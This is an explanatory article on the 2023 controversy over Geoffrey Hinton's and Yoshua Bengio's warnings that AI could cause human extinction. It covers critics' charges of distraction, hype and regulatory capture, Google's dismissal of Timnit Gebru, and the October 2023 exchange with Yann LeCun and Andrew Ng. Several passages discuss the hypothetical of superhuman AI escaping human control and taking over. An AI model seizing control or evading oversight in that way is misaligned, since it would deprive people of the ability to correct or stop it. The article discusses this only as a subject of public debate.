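# Accusations that Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's AI extinction warnings served hype or regulatory capture

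## The warnings of 2023 and the three charges against them

In 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Both had spent their careers on deep learning, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in which a network of simple connected units (a neural network) learns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For years they had treated extinction by AI as a remote prospect, and their change of mind made headlines and drew accusations. Scholars of AI ethics objected that talk of extinction took attention from people whom AI systems already harm. Some researchers thought such talk exaggerated what the technology could do. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng, a former Google researcher, argued that the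 fear of extinction helped large companies obtain rules that would shut out their rivals.

### The four researchers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, credited them with the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Journalists began calling them the godfathers of AI.

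Hinton took up neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. He later gave up a post at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, according to *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023). In 2012 he and his Toronto students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built a network that taught itself to identify common objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for the company they had founded, and Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years. When he left in May 2023, aged 75, he was a vice president and engineering fellow there, according to Time's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He was also an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

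Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and the scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, written for the Associated Press, that Bengio was the only one of the three laureates who never took a job with a technology giant. Fortune, however, describes him as a former adviser to Microsoft and a collaborator with IBM.

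LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta's strategy, which matters to the dispute, was to let outsiders download, run and modify the trained parameters of its Llama language models. People often call such models open source, though "open-weight" is more exact. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, in 2011. By 2023 he ran DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches machine learning online and publishes his newsletter, *The Batch*.

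### What Hinton and Bengio had said before

Both men had given the subject some attention before 2023. In January 2015, AI researchers, legal scholars and people worried about AI safety met in Puerto Rico, and the meeting led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". A blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun among the signatories. The letter was mild, and a researcher could sign it without believing that machines would threaten anyone soon.

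*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (23 November 2015), records Hinton's view at the time. At a conference at the Royal Society in London, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI to be achieved "no sooner than 2070." He also expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether humans could control AI, he answered that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence." His later reversal was therefore much more about when AI would arrive than about whether it would be dangerous.

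Bengio had complained of hype in much the same terms seven years before critics accused him of it. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview published on 29 January 2016, Knight (2016) asked him about Elon Musk's fear that researchers might "unleash the demon". Bengio replied that some people were "grossly overestimating" the field's progress, and that machines improved themselves only slowly and in specialised ways. For the foreseeable future, he worried about misuse (military applications, manipulative advertising and the loss of jobs), "not computers taking over the world". He also complained that companies liked to tell customers that AI was almost here and that they would be the ones to deliver it.

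In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes his old position without defending it. He had considered human-level AI plausible but "decades to centuries away". In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on losing control of AI. He followed the argument but carried on with his research as before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to revise his estimate, and by the middle of 2023 he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence.

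In 2019 LeCun co-wrote an article in *Scientific American* arguing that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Fortune quoted the article in May 2023 and reported that his view had not changed.

### From the pause letter to the October quarrel

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The first public protest Bengio signed after these releases was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control over civilisation, and objected to leaving decisions about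 such risks to "unelected tech leaders". They also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of very large computing facilities, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

Hinton did not sign. He was still at Google, and he told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly before resigning. In a CBS interview that March, however, he said that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). Asked about the chances that AI could wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*).

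News that Hinton had left Google came on 1 May. He said he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. He praised Google as a "proper steward" of the technology and did not accuse it of anything. Two days later he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic, and that simply announcing doom would not help.

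The document at the centre of the dispute, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group. It consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton's name stands first and Bengio's second. Below them are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed three companies that were building the most advanced systems. The New York Times counted more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and see how many others shared them. They kept the text so short that it contains no policy on licences, open-weight models, who should regulate whom or anything else.

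Critics have focused on the company heads who signed the statement and said less about two facts in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader from Meta had signed, and the organisers wrote that it was "crucial" to address the damage AI was already doing. Their comment does not refute the complaint that the campaign drew attention away from that damage, since most readers saw the statement and not the release, but it does show that the organisers never asked anyone to choose between addressing present harms and addressing the risk of extinction.

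Press coverage sometimes went further than the two men's own statements. The BBC reported in a headline on 31 May that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Fortune and other outlets repeated the phrase. Bengio has denied saying this. By his account, he said it was emotionally challenging for someone who had built a career on doing something useful to wonder whether the work was dangerous.

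The laureates' disagreement became a public debate on 22 June, when Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Griffiths (2023) interviewed the participants for the event. The dispute grew sharper in October. Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring on strict regulation and shut down competition. Hinton answered him on the social network X, and LeCun answered Hinton. VentureBeat, which followed the exchange, noted that only a year earlier LeCun and Hinton had together defended deep learning against critics who thought it had stalled.

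### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In this dispute it nearly always means extinction. The people who warn of it think it could happen in more than one way. Bengio lists carelessness, malicious use by humans, and loss of control over highly autonomous systems. LeCun's argument that machines will never want to dominate anyone therefore addresses loss of control but not malicious use.

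Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation, fake sexual images and the exploitation of the workers who label data. Job losses and election manipulation, both of which Hinton and Bengio spoke of, only partly fit this definition in 2023, because some of the damage was real and some was forecast.

Hype means claims that overstate what a technology can do or soon will do. A warning can be hype, just as a sales pitch can, if it exaggerates the technology's present or future abilities.

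Regulatory capture has the longest academic history of the four. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a legal scholar's case against writing new laws for each new technology, quotes the line and gives the usual explanation. A badly designed rule may be worth a great deal to a few established firms while costing each member of the public very little, so only the firms organise. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research defines capture broadly as special interests influencing state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that should control them. The 2023 accusation fits only the broad definition, because most AI products were still largely unregulated and there was hardly an agency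 to manipulate. LeCun used the term in this broad sense when he warned that regulating AI research in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He did not object to regulating finished products.

### The charges, and three questions inside them

The distraction charge is that extinction warnings draw attention, money and regulation away from present harms. It appeared in print within two days of Hinton's departure. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team before the company forced her out, told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

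The exaggeration charge is that the warnings overstate what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do. In the same report, Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design ChatGPT runs on, called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of the models. Gomez was by then chief executive of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested.

One charge is that the warnings serve incumbents by helping them obtain rules that smaller firms and open-weight developers cannot meet. Ng argued in *The Batch* that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let technology lobbyists win regulations that suppress open source.

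Each of these charges can include up to three accusations. The first is that the people giving the warnings do not believe them, or give them for gain. The second is that the warnings have made things worse, whatever the intention. The third is that the warnings are false. Each accusation can be true or false independently of the others, since a sincere person can unknowingly help a lobbyist, and the danger a lobbyist exploits can be real. They also require different evidence. Evidence of motive includes what people gave up or gained, and what they said before they had anything to gain. Evidence of effects comes from surveys, budgets and the text of laws. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on the machines and the people who use them, so evidence about Hinton's finances would not settle it.

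Mitchell's complaint is partly about effect and partly about character. She was upset that Hinton had said nothing during his years of influence at Google, particularly after the company in 2020 forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Ng's accusation of "lying" concerns motive, though he aimed it at large companies and did not name Hinton or Bengio. Hinton took it as a conspiracy theory and replied, in a post that Business Insider quotes, that it did not fit with his leaving Google to speak freely. That is a reasonable answer about his own motive, but it doesn't address what Google or OpenAI wanted or how lobbyists used his words.

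LeCun was more careful than Ng. He wrote that he had not used the word "lying", and that some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk but wrong, and inclined to exaggerate it. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code. By writing "inadvertently", LeCun accepted that they were acting in good faith. He argues that his two fellow laureates' warnings are mistaken and do harm, and Hinton's resignation from Google, whatever he gave up by it, is not evidence against either claim.

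## The AI ethics scholars' case that the warnings neglect people already harmed

Some AI ethics scholars had worked at Google while Hinton was a senior researcher there, and in 2023 they criticized him for having said nothing in public when colleagues who had warned about AI lost their jobs. They and many others also argued that the extinction warnings distract from harm already being done, because the public, reporters and legislators can pay attention to only so much at once. Bengio never worked for Google, so the complaint about silence concerns only Hinton. The argument about attention applies to both men, although O'Brien noted that Bengio had spoken for years about biased data, automated weapons and the loss of jobs.

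### The dismissals at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied AI's social effects. Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had already published a well-known study of facial recognition. They found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

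In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors surveyed the known faults of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. They called such models "stochastic parrots", a name the paper has gone by ever since, because in their view a model strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean. They also wrote that training text from sources such as Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit contained a disproportionate share of racist and misogynistic views, which the models would amplify. Women and girls made up less than 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors, and two-thirds of Reddit's users were men.

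Other researchers had already seen this happen with GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. When they gave it "the Black man worked as", it continued with "a pimp for 15 years", whereas it made the white man a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and president of the United States. Filtering out offensive words was an imperfect remedy because it also removed some of what gay people had written using words they had reclaimed.

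Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference before the dispute began. In late November 2020, an executive named Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract it or remove her name and her team's names. Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company found the work unacceptable. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. The unnamed critics thought the paper was too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

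Gebru offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process. If Google refused, she would leave once her team could manage without her. She also wrote to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing her message to the mailing list.

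Google said Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of research, called the paper subpar and said it had not gone through the proper approval process. He conceded that it surveyed "valid concerns", and in 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her departure. Thousands of Google employees and outside experts signed a protest letter.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. She was confident that sexism and racism had played a part in Gebru's removal, and she had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside the company. Google said that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential documents. Her case is a less clear example than Gebru's of a company punishing research, because Google's stated reason for firing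 her was her handling of documents, which she had gathered because of what had happened to Gebru.

### Hinton's silence and his remark on CNN

Jake Tapper of CNN raised this history with Hinton on 2 May 2023, the day after the news of his resignation, and asked whether he wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton corrected Tapper for referring to Gebru as a man, then said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also said that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving the company (CNN, 2023). When Tapper then asked about regulation, Hinton described himself as just a scientist who wanted to "sort of blow the whistle".

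If "existential" means threatening humanity's survival, Hinton's remark is nearly true by definition, because Gebru had never claimed that biased language models would kill everyone. But Tapper had asked about colleagues who lost their jobs, and Hinton did not answer that by ranking dangers. Viewers could easily conclude that he thought the colleagues' concerns had not been worth defending.

Meredith Whittaker gave the fullest statement of the complaint later that week. She had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build image-recognition technology for American military drones, and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to leave. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind an encrypted messaging service. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*,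 she called Hinton's round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers.

Whittaker thought Hinton's silence mattered because raising concerns inside a company works only if the people who raise them are safe, and their safety depends on colleagues defending them when the company retaliates. Someone who stays quiet during that retaliation, she argued, is "tacitly endorsing" an environment that punishes people for speaking up. She had not seen Hinton at any of the employees' rallies, or seen him offer support when Google hired a firm to resist union organising. She granted that speaking out is easier after leaving, but thought it no more effective. In her view, employees have more power when they stay and refuse together to do the work.

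She also noticed that the people who had come forward earliest, and with the most specific concerns, were generally women, particularly Black women and other women of colour. Yet the public seemed to accept that there was a danger only when "the father" said so.

Whittaker took Hinton's CNN remark to mean that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential to him, a rich man with investments in AI companies. The following week, campaigners from several countries made a similar objection in an open letter, which the advocacy group Free Press published and announced in *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. They rejected the premise that "only wealthy white men" decide what counts as an existential threat. They wrote that technology had always been an existential threat to marginalised communities, because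 others had repeatedly used it to keep them in an inferior position.

Hinton's critics used "existential" differently from him, to describe threats to the lives and standing of particular people. Porcha Woodruff, for instance, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking because of a false facial recognition match. Her case shows that the harm is real and serious, but not that Hinton was wrong to think extinction would be worse.

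Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment, but he gave an answer that August, which Rolling Stone India printed. He said he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He still considered the replacement of humans by a more intelligent machine a graver threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he added that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

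Hinton and Whittaker agree that he deliberately kept silent about Gebru. His explanation weakens her claim that silence amounts to endorsement, since someone who cannot tell which side is right is not necessarily endorsing either. It is less convincing as a reply to her broader point. Hinton could have objected to a secret review without deciding whether the paper was good or whether Gebru had technically resigned, and given his seniority, he risked much less by speaking than she did. His explanation also doesn't cover his silence about Mitchell or the employees who had organised earlier. His resignation lends Whittaker some support, because he too had concluded that he could not speak freely about AI while he worked for Google.

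The complaint bears on how much credit Hinton deserves as a whistleblower, and Whittaker gave separate reasons for doubting that AI could cause extinction.

### The argument from scarce attention

The objection that fear of superhuman machines distracts from present harms is older than Hinton's resignation. Simonite quotes Gebru as writing, well before the quarrel at Google, that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, including the linguist Emily Bender, replied to the pause letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. In the reply, they named Bengio and Elon Musk among the letter's signatories (DAIR, 2023).

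Gebru and her co-authors listed harms that they thought the letter ignored. Synthetic text and images were spreading through the world's information, power was becoming concentrated among a handful of people, and companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that enriched a few firms. Rolling Stone India reported that content moderators in Kenya watched videos of child sexual abuse, murder and suicide so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise explicit material. Some took home as little as $1.32 an hour.

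They blamed the neglect on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the welfare of people in the far future. They wrote that it was dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", partly because readers who fear "powerful digital minds" come to hold the machine responsible instead of the people who build and deploy it. They therefore wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work the companies had taken.

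Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is slightly overstated. Its signatories warned of propaganda and asked for legal liability, and Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of its proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. But the letter offered nothing to data workers or artists.

After Hinton resigned, critics made the same argument about him. Mitchell told O'Brien that Hinton's choice of worries was a "privilege". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team until Musk bought the company, similarly told Rolling Stone that people who are wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality come to think the world's biggest problem is whether AI might set off a nuclear weapon. Such privilege may explain why they worry about this, but it does not show that they are mistaken.

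Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hinton by name on 15 May. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems, including AI's use of natural resources. They wrote in the institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a medium-sized data centre needs an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and that the data needed to calculate the true total is not public.

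Whittaker returned to the subject in a Berlin speech that June, which Meyer (2023) reported in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*. She argued that talk of existential risk drew attention away from bias, disinformation and the use of AI to scan people's phones, which would bypass the encryption of their messages and entrench mass surveillance. When Meyer asked whether she saw any good uses for current AI, she declined to base her hopes on hypothetical benefits, which was consistent with her distrust of forecasts of doom.

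The critics also suspected that companies preferred to focus on the distant danger because it cost them less. Alex Hanna, the research director of Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed out that AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender considered toothless and too concerned with theoretical threats. Meanwhile, they wrote, management software was helping employers underpay workers, and firms were laying people off and rehiring them at lower wages to correct machine output. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

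The suspicion is plausible for some of the warnings but not for others. The Statement on AI Risk contains no policy, so the head of a company could sign it without agreeing to spend or change anything, whereas a duty to pay artists for training data would be expensive at once. Complying with the pause letter, however, would also have been very expensive for a company. Hanna and Bender do not name Hinton or Bengio, and their accusation of deliberate misdirection concerns the companies. Hinton had nonetheless told Tapper on CNN that he did not think progress could be stopped, and that technology companies were the people most likely to see how to keep AI under control. Those remarks were bound to trouble critics such as Whittaker, who saw control by a handful of corporations as the main danger.

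The editors of *Nature* adopted the argument in June 2023, in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's main points. The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and called it "fearmongering". They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms because it encouraged investment and weakened the arguments for regulating the industry.

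A few months later, Ng made almost the opposite complaint, that fear of extinction would bring strict regulation. Both complaints could be right if governments regulated powerful future systems but not today's products, which is close to what Hanna and Bender feared.

The argument succeeds only if attention to extinction comes at the expense of attention to present harms. It might instead displace some unrelated subject, or make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, still accepts that discussing it draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, though it warns that such an emotive subject could backfire. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether one concern crowds out the other.

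### Replies to the argument about attention

In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answered people who had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He replied that a democracy holds many discussions at once. It would be unusual to tell campaigners to stop talking about climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour, or to stop discussing long-term climate effects so that people could concentrate on adapting now. He would understand the request if someone had a strong argument that AI catastrophes were impossible, since his warnings would then only add noise, but he does not think anyone has one. He also does not accept that the danger must be distant, because people inside the leading laboratories say that human-level AI could be a few years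 away, and laws and treaties may take longer than that.

His comparison with child labour does not fully answer the objection. Child labour and climate change mostly have their own laws, officials and experts, so one is unlikely to displace the other. Discrimination by AI and extinction by AI often fall to the same legislators and reporters, and may have to share a bill or hearing. His comparison between slowing climate change and adapting to it is closer, because those two compete for the same money and officials' time, and governments still have to do both.

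Bengio also argues that the two groups are political allies, since both want governments to protect the public through regulation and oversight. Opponents of regulation, he says, often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead with AI. Technology lobbyists have already deflected or watered down legislation in many countries, and infighting among people who want regulation makes effective oversight less likely.

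The reply to the pause letter partly supports Bengio, since its authors shared several of the letter's aims. But two groups that both want regulation can still want different rules. A legislature with time for one AI bill may have to choose between starting with the treatment of data workers and starting with audits of the most powerful models. Bengio observes that recent proposals tend to cover both short-term and long-term risks, which is encouraging, but he does not say how the two groups should settle their priorities when a bill cannot cover both.

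Nothing in his essay concerns Gebru's dismissal or Hinton's behaviour at Google, so it leaves Whittaker's complaint about conduct untouched.

Jan Brauner, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Bengio's institute, Mila, went further than Bengio in their Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. If they are right, some measures would serve both purposes. Legal responsibility for developers is an obvious candidate, because the signatories of the pause letter and Gebru's group both asked for it.

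The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to the *Nature* editorial within weeks. Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price was its former academic director, so neither was neutral in the dispute. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They added that the dangers are connected. If addictive algorithms are contributing to a mental health crisis, for example, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

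Price alone wrote the longer version, *Big bang, low bar*, which appeared in May 2024. The title is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, whereas its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

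Price therefore places a heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk of extinction. If they are wrong, everything may be lost, whereas taking the risk seriously by mistake wastes some effort. He thinks they need an exceptionally strong case, and that the editors of *Nature* could not possibly have had one.

A common objection is that such a rule would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price considers this reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Bengio makes the same point with a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm. He accepts that such figures are opinions, not measurements, but the rule depends only on whether the risk is small enough to ignore.

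Price has a good answer to the editors' contrast between existential risks and "actual risks", since an engineer would call even an unlikely disaster a risk. He also grants that time and money are finite and that people have to choose, but he recommends a "joined-up approach" without proposing how much of either should go to each danger. An ethics scholar might even find his rule alarming. If the size of a disaster decides how much attention it gets, as well as whether people may ignore it, extinction will come ahead of wrongful arrest on almost any estimate of its probability. Hinton had ranked the two dangers in that order on CNN.

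Price's account of the *Challenger* disaster helps Hinton's critics more. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours against launching in freezing weather, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Price concludes that institutions should listen to their experts, especially when the news is unwelcome, and should stop managers from overriding them on safety. He has in mind scientists who warn of extinction, but Gebru also describes managers overruling specialists whose job was to look for dangers. By Price's rule, Google should have listened to her.

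## The case of LeCun, Ng and open-source advocates that the warnings serve large companies

Ng and LeCun, like many of the ethics scholars, thought technology companies stood to gain from the fear of extinction. They expected the gain to come from regulation that suited the companies, such as licences and limits on research. A firm with many lawyers and a closed product can comply with such rules more easily than a start-up or a university group that gives its models away.

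### The exchange of October 2023

Ng began the quarrel on 25 October 2023 with *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, the opening letter of *Feel the Fear*, the Halloween issue of *The Batch*. He described seeking out people who feared extinction and asking how it might happen. Some imagined a malicious person building a bioweapon with AI. Others thought an AI system might destroy humanity inadvertently, as humans have destroyed other species. Ng found these answers "frustratingly vague". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would never lead aliens here to wipe everyone out.

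Ng did not doubt that many of the people warning of extinction were sincere, but he said others had something to gain. Individuals could turn attention into speaking fees, non-profit groups could raise funds, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. He also accused some lobbyists for large companies of telling policymakers that AI was so dangerous that large models should require a government licence. He had only thin evidence that the fear had already done harm. Some school pupils, on courses designed by a company that his investment firm had backed, had heard that AI might end humanity and wanted no part in it.

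LeCun joined in on 29 October with a reply to Max Tegmark, the physicist whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter. Tegmark had told him on X that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio and others could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun answered that the other side was doing the lobbying, and named three company heads who, he wrote, were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

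LeCun's post accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Amodei, the heads of three rival companies. DailyAI embedded the post, and a contributor to the forum thread *Regulate Us!* copied it in full. Both versions name Amodei, as does the quotation in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* wrongly replaces Amodei with Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist.

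LeCun made a different complaint about the scientists, saying that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who were lobbying for a ban on open research and development. He told Tegmark that if their "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which "you and I would identify as a catastrophe". Though his language was harsh, LeCun was also saying that he and Tegmark wanted to avoid the same outcome.

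In an interview with CNBC, Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He thought discussions about regulating superintelligent systems should start early, and he listed misinformation, deepfakes and bias among the problems that needed immediate attention. His denial proves little, since a company seeking favourable rules would also deny it.

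The *Australian Financial Review* published its interview with Ng on 30 October under the headline "Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger" (reproduced in Best of AI, 2023). VentureBeat attributed the word "lying" to Ng. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) uses the milder "inflating" in its headline and "lying" in its summary. In the passage reporters quoted most fully, Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. Even without the word "lying", this accuses the companies of dishonesty, because it means they spread the fear for commercial reasons.

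Ng thought two "bad ideas" were worse in combination: that AI could make humanity extinct, and that burdensome licensing would make AI safer. Together, he said, they produced the "colossally dumb" proposal to license AI, which would "crush innovation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He said he supported "thoughtful regulation". In a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, he compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with too many uses to list, and wanted governments to regulate particular applications.

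Hinton replied on 31 October that his departure from Google did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". But Ng had not claimed that everyone who warns of extinction works for a company, and companies could exaggerate a fear that Hinton sincerely held. That June, Ng had written in *Existential Risk?* that AI scientists he respected had signed the Statement on AI Risk.

LeCun's reply, that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" businesses to shut out open research, came the same day, according to DailyAI.

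LeCun was less consistent than Ng in accusing companies of lying. Commenting on Ng's interview, he joked that at least one big technology company was publishing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". He meant Meta, his employer, and implied that the others were lying. He then withdrew the implication and instead blamed an "unwarranted superiority complex", which he said led some technology leaders to believe that they could be trusted with powerful AI but the public could not. He also thought they were wrong to expect superhuman AI soon and to assume that it would resemble today's language models.

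Bengio responded in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2 November 2023). He considered it dangerous to dismiss the risk without strong evidence, and pointed out that LeCun himself thought machines could plausibly reach human-level ability within a few years to a few decades. But he shared much of LeCun's political worry. He said governments writing regulations should listen to "independent voices" as well as companies. He described existential risk as one problem and the concentration of power as "the number two problem".

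The four men remained on good terms. Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google, and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about good friends who disagree.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

LeCun's word "inadvertently" fits a well-known theory of regulation. Yandle set it out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 he had taken a government post reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew a good deal. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

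Yandle concluded that many firms want protection from competitors, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while appearing to serve only the public. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

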